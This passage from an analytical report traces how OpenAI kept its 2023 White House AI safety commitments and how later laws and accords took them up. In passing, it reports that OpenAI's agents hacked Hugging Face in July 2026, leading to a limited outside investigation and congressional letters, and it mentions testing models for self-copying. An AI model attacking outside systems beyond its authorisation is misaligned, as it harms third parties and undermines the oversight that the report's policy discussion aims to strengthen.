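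NDTV's account of the reply includes no plan for meeting the White House commitments. OpenAI's February 2025 update, which publicly described its safety and security measures, came closer to fulfilling request 12.

Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024), both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to Altman on 8 August with questions that Kwon's reply had left open. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received and how many had reached the board. They also asked which models were capable enough to need the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and whether the US AI Safety Institute would be able to delay or stop a release. Another question was whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. Most of the letter dealt with whistleblowers and Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI.

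A week earlier the Republican senator Chuck Grassley had also written to OpenAI, worried that its agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators. Employment contracts affect how much anyone can learn about most of the commitments. The public learned about the one-week GPT-4o tests, for example, because people who knew about them talked to a newspaper.

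### The one-year assessments

On the day the senators sent their letter, MIT Technology Review published *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (Heikkila, 2024). Heikkila asked all seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Every company except Inflection answered, and outside researchers commented. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), Heikkila found that the companies had made technical changes such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research. There was less evidence of progress on sharing information, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and reporting to the public. Heikkila relied heavily on the companies' short answers, so the article shows more about what they were willing to claim than about whether the claims were true.

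Transformer gave more weight to outside critics. Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed AI companies' safety work for the website AI Lab Watch, said that most of the companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. One of his examples was OpenAI's bug bounty, which excluded problems with the models. He counted that exclusion as a failure, but also said that the fourth commitment was worded so vaguely that such a bounty "arguably complies". Both judgments are reasonable, since the bounty fitted the commitment's wording but missed much of its purpose.

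OpenAI did better than some of its rivals on testing. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the first commitment. OpenAI had let outsiders test GPT-4 for this ability before the commitments.

Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders did not know the results of the companies' red-teaming or exactly what they were testing for. This was an overstatement for OpenAI, whose system cards described tests and findings. But OpenAI chose what to include in them, and it had not yet published GPT-4o's when the article came out.

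### A score of 25 out of 30

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. They split the seventh commitment, for example, into four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, and protecting children. A company scored 1 if it had published enough to show that it met the indicator and 0 if it had not.

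The researchers scored all 16 signatories, producing 480 scores in total. They used only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship model. Two of the four researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. All four then settled the disagreements together. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

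OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3 percent, the highest score of any company. The average was about 53 percent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13.3 percent. OpenAI led Anthropic by only one indicator, and the two scorers had initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the items, so the scores don't show that OpenAI kept its commitments better than Anthropic did. They are much stronger evidence that OpenAI did better than the average company.

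| Commitment | Indicators OpenAI met | OpenAI's score | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% |
| Marking of AI content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
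| Socially useful AI | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |

The overall score gives every indicator the same weight, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts for more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws, with two. Giving each commitment the same weight instead means averaging OpenAI's eight scores:

(1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1 + 1 + 5/7 + 3/4 + 2/3) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.85

OpenAI's result rises slightly, to 85 percent, and its lead over Anthropic grows to about eight points. It comes first either way.

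Wang and colleagues give two averages for the whole group on the security of model weights, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. They list Palantir among the companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their table of scores, which accounts for the difference. The group's high average for marking AI content is misleading because companies that make no audio or visual models received the points automatically. OpenAI makes such models, so it did not receive the points automatically.

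OpenAI missed these five indicators:

- a programme to detect insider threats
- reporting a model's limitations
- reporting the uses for which a model is appropriate
- empowering its trust and safety teams
- helping citizens understand AI

No company met the indicator on helping citizens, and only Google and Inflection met the one on trust and safety teams. OpenAI listed safeguards against insider threats in its February 2025 update, two months too late to count. OpenAI's two misses on public reporting are more surprising, because the sixth commitment is the firmest of the eight and the company was known for its system cards. Anthropic received full marks for public reporting, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia also scored higher than OpenAI.

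### What the score leaves out

OpenAI could rank first in this table five months after the senators' letter because Wang and colleagues gave credit for documented steps, even if the steps were inadequate or the company's other conduct conflicted with them. The senators were responding to press reports, which Wang and colleagues had excluded on principle.

The two approaches can produce very different results, as the bug bounty shows. OpenAI received both available points for rewarding people who report flaws, although its main bounty excluded problems with the models when Transformer examined it that summer. OpenAI also received all three points for red-teaming. It had tested in every area that the first commitment lists, and the rubric had no indicator for whether a week of testing was long enough.

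The method can also be too harsh. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the sixth commitment, so a company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero for security. OpenAI publishes a lot, which helps it in any ranking based on disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but argue that companies could usually say more without harming their security or their business. They cite as a good example Anthropic's web page, which lists each of its commitments beside what the company has done about it.

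It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues, who include Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, want companies to publish reports that would help answer this. OpenAI had external red-teaming and a system card before July 2023, so several of its 25 points may reflect practices it already had. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent, though both groups had had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were closer to the commitments from the start.

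OpenAI's agreement with the US AI Safety Institute is more likely to have resulted from the commitments. OpenAI had no such agreement before them, and this one earned it the point for sharing information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic received. But the senators' pressure and OpenAI's own interest in good relations with Washington could explain the agreement just as well as a promise made a year earlier.

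### Checks in 2026

Later assessments put more weight on quality and judged OpenAI more severely. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, gave OpenAI a C in its AI Safety Index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Google DeepMind also got a C, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that OpenAI and four other companies completed.

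The reviewers said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. OpenAI made no such promise to the White House, so the C does not measure whether it kept its commitments there. Axios noted that several of the reviewers were prominent researchers and advocates already worried about advanced AI. A panel with different views might have graded more generously, but the institute applied the same standard to every company, and OpenAI still ranked near the top.

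Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI again after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat in the House, called the company's answers to his first letter insufficient. He still wanted to know how OpenAI had rated the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards had been in place before the tests began. He also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident, and noted that it had named none in its reply. The second commitment, on sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, covers that question, but Casar did not cite it.

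Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a week later and did not mention the commitments either. Both men objected to the limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that investigated the hack. Casar wrote that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Blumenthal (2026), citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation. He asked Altman whether OpenAI had refused any of the investigators' requests. He also argued that the case showed the need for mandatory independent audits, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require.

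## What later frameworks took from the commitments

The commitments had their clearest influence on other voluntary agreements. A G7 code of conduct and a set of promises made in Seoul reuse much of their wording, and OpenAI made all eight of its 2023 promises again in Seoul. European and Californian laws now require part of what OpenAI promised in 2023, though lawmakers drew those requirements largely from other sources. The Trump administration's 2026 framework for testing AI models has little in common with the 2023 text except that it is also voluntary.

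### The second round and the executive order

On 12 September 2023, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven signatories. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin, described the new commitments as mirroring those made in July. But Wang and colleagues pointed out that the White House had changed the scope clause. The new commitments covered models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company", instead of models beyond the industry frontier.

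Under the July wording, a company behind the leaders would have had almost no obligations. Cohere, for instance, could have released its best model ever without red-teaming it, as long as GPT-4 was still better. The new wording didn't apply to OpenAI, but if it had, it would always have covered OpenAI's best model, even when a rival had a stronger one. It probably wouldn't have settled the dispute over GPT-4.1, because OpenAI already had a more powerful model, o1.

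In the July fact sheet, preserved by AGORA, the administration announced that it was also developing an executive order. President Biden signed it on 30 October as Executive Order 14110, and the White House presented it as building on the commitments. The order used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to require reports from companies training the largest models. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and red-teaming results, who held their model weights, and how they protected those weights.

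The order therefore turned parts of the first and third commitments into a binding duty to report. It set no security standard for companies to meet, and the reports went to the government, not the public. For content marking, it directed agencies to study the available methods and write guidance, but placed no duty on OpenAI.

The order also replaced the scope clause's comparison between models with a compute threshold. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about a fifth of the main threshold, so the order, like the commitments, was aimed at the next generation of models. But under the order, a company could work out in advance whether a model was covered, regardless of what its rivals released.

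This duty lasted less than fifteen months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not undo the commitments, as Wang and colleagues noted, because they were the companies' own promises rather than government demands.

### The G7, Bletchley Park and Seoul

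The G7 countries published their code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as Biden's order. Its eleven points include versions of all eight commitments. Both the code and the commitments suggest bounties, contests and prizes to reward people who report flaws, which is too close a match to be a coincidence. The White House had also said in July that it wanted the commitments to support the G7's work.

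Under the G7 code, companies should manage risks throughout a model's life instead of concentrating on the period before release. The code adds the protection of personal data and intellectual property. It is not binding, but in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a standard public questionnaire on how companies follow it. OpenAI was among the first to say it would complete the questionnaire. The White House never set up anything similar for the 2023 commitments.

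Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their policies in nine areas. Most of these areas, including red-teaming, the security of model weights and the marking of AI content, overlapped with the commitments. In a post that October, OpenAI said the progress it was reporting for the summit included work within the scope of its July commitments.

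The British list also included "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what to do as models approach dangerous abilities. OpenAI was still writing its policy on this, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The eight "best practices" they agreed to implement are the eight White House commitments, in the same order and nearly the same words.

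The Seoul text added a rule for when to stop, which the White House commitments lacked. Companies agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. They also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The idea of thresholds came from policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. However, each company sets its own thresholds, and no one can penalise a company for ignoring them.

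Two differences in wording matter for OpenAI. The Seoul text covers models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them, so a rival's launch a week earlier would be less likely to take an OpenAI model out of scope. It also has no expiry clause, so even if the 2023 commitments have lapsed, OpenAI has made the same eight promises with no set end date.

### OpenAI's February 2025 update

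OpenAI published its update on voluntary commitments shortly before the Paris summit and about three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The update mentions the commitments made at "Bletchley and Seoul" but does not name the White House.

But OpenAI was clearly still working from the White House text. It lists the system cards it had released "since signing the voluntary commitments", and the first two are for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4's vision features. Both came out in early autumn 2023, before either summit, so the list only makes sense if it starts from the July 2023 commitments. OpenAI also describes the contents of its system cards in almost the same words as the sixth commitment, including the phrase "societal risks such as fairness and bias".

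OpenAI may have left out the name because the new administration was hostile to Biden's AI policy. The company may also simply have referred to earlier summits because it wrote the update for a summit. A reader who didn't know the 2023 text would not learn from the update that the White House commitments existed.

### Whether the commitments are still in force

OpenAI has made no known public statement on whether the 2023 commitments still apply. The last clear sign that it considered itself bound came in July 2024, when its spokesperson cited them in defending the GPT-4o tests. Whether they still apply therefore depends on the expiry clause and on how many of the same issues the law now covers.

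**Testing.** Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required OpenAI to evaluate its most powerful new models, including by adversarial testing. OpenAI also signed the accompanying code of practice, under which companies should generally also use independent evaluators. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The company must disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027.

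**Weight security.** The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models. SB 53 requires OpenAI to describe how it protects unreleased model weights and to follow that description, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general can now enforce a version of the third commitment, which was voluntary in 2023.

**Content marking.** The law goes further than the commitments here. The AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text as well as on images, sound and video. The original start date was August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover marking, but another California law, SB 942, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool. A detector open only to selected testers, like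 OpenAI's for DALL·E 3, would not satisfy SB 942.

SB 53 requires companies to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so OpenAI could not legally publish a system card three months after releasing a model the law covers, as it did with GPT-4o. In the EU, companies send their fullest reports to regulators and publish summaries only where these help to manage the risks. The sixth commitment requires OpenAI to publish the results of tests for bias, but neither law does.

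Whether these laws cover a model depends largely on how much computing power was used to train it. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California and New York use 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's strictest rules but not those of California's SB 53, however popular it became.

Most of the similarities between the commitments and later frameworks did not come from borrowing. The European Parliament adopted its position on rules for large AI models in June 2023, a month before the commitments. California's legislators cited the safety frameworks that companies had begun to publish, so the Seoul commitments and the Preparedness Framework influenced SB 53 more directly than the White House text did.

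All four subjects are now covered by law somewhere that OpenAI does business. The other four commitments remain mostly voluntary, apart from duties to report serious incidents to the authorities. The more natural reading is that the commitments still stand, because the companies made them to the American government, whose preamble referred to future binding obligations, and no federal law has replaced them. OpenAI could argue that European law has ended its promises on the subjects that law covers, since the expiry clause names no country. If those promises did lapse, the main losses would be the commitments to test for bias and publish the results, and to use outside red-teamers for models not sold in Europe.

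### The 2026 federal framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

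OpenAI attended a White House meeting on the framework on 4 August with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement.

OpenAI's 2023 commitments covered much more than the order's framework, which contains nothing on content marking, public reports or research on societal risks. The framework's tests concern hacking, whereas the first commitment also covered biological weapons, self-copying and bias. But in 2023 OpenAI tested its own models and chose the outside testers, while under the framework the government examines the model. That is a much stronger check if the examiners are competent and independent.

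The framework is also less voluntary than it looks. Forlini reported that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July. A company that has seen a competitor's models taken off the market may not feel free to decline a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

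Anyone could read the 2023 commitments on OpenAI's website. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said it had finished the 2026 framework on time but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The known details come from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. Nolan's source said that the framework did not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", which is the same problem as with "overall more powerful" in the 2023 scope clause. A framework limited to closed models would not cover any model whose weights OpenAI publishes.

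One reported rule would go beyond the 2023 commitments by requiring the developer to keep the model in a high-security environment during the review and limit its own employees' access. The commitments dealt mainly with public releases and did not restrict how OpenAI used an unreleased model internally.

Secrecy could be justified for the tests themselves, since a published hacking benchmark would help companies train models to pass it, but it is harder to justify for the definitions and procedures. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, argued in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed the full text to write its own rules. The framework was still unpublished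 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no public version is known to have appeared since.

On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a closer successor to the 2023 commitments. Greg Brockman, who had represented OpenAI at the 2023 announcement, signed for the company. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

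The auditor and the board committee address critics' objection that the 2023 commitments had no monitor. But the accord drops the promises on content marking and public reports, so an auditor could find serious problems at OpenAI and the public might not hear about them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Like the 2023 text, the accord allows for later laws, in a reference that Basu (2026) called vague in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. There is no evidence that its drafters worked from the Biden commitments.

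The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to trigger the expiry clause. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with members of both parties on 23 July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require model cards (documents similar to system cards), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. OpenAI had asked for a federal law of this general kind in June, when it proposed building national rules on state laws including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explained.

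The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that in late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was still pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face hack. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. No floor vote on the FRONTIER Act has been reported since. Duball wrote at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.
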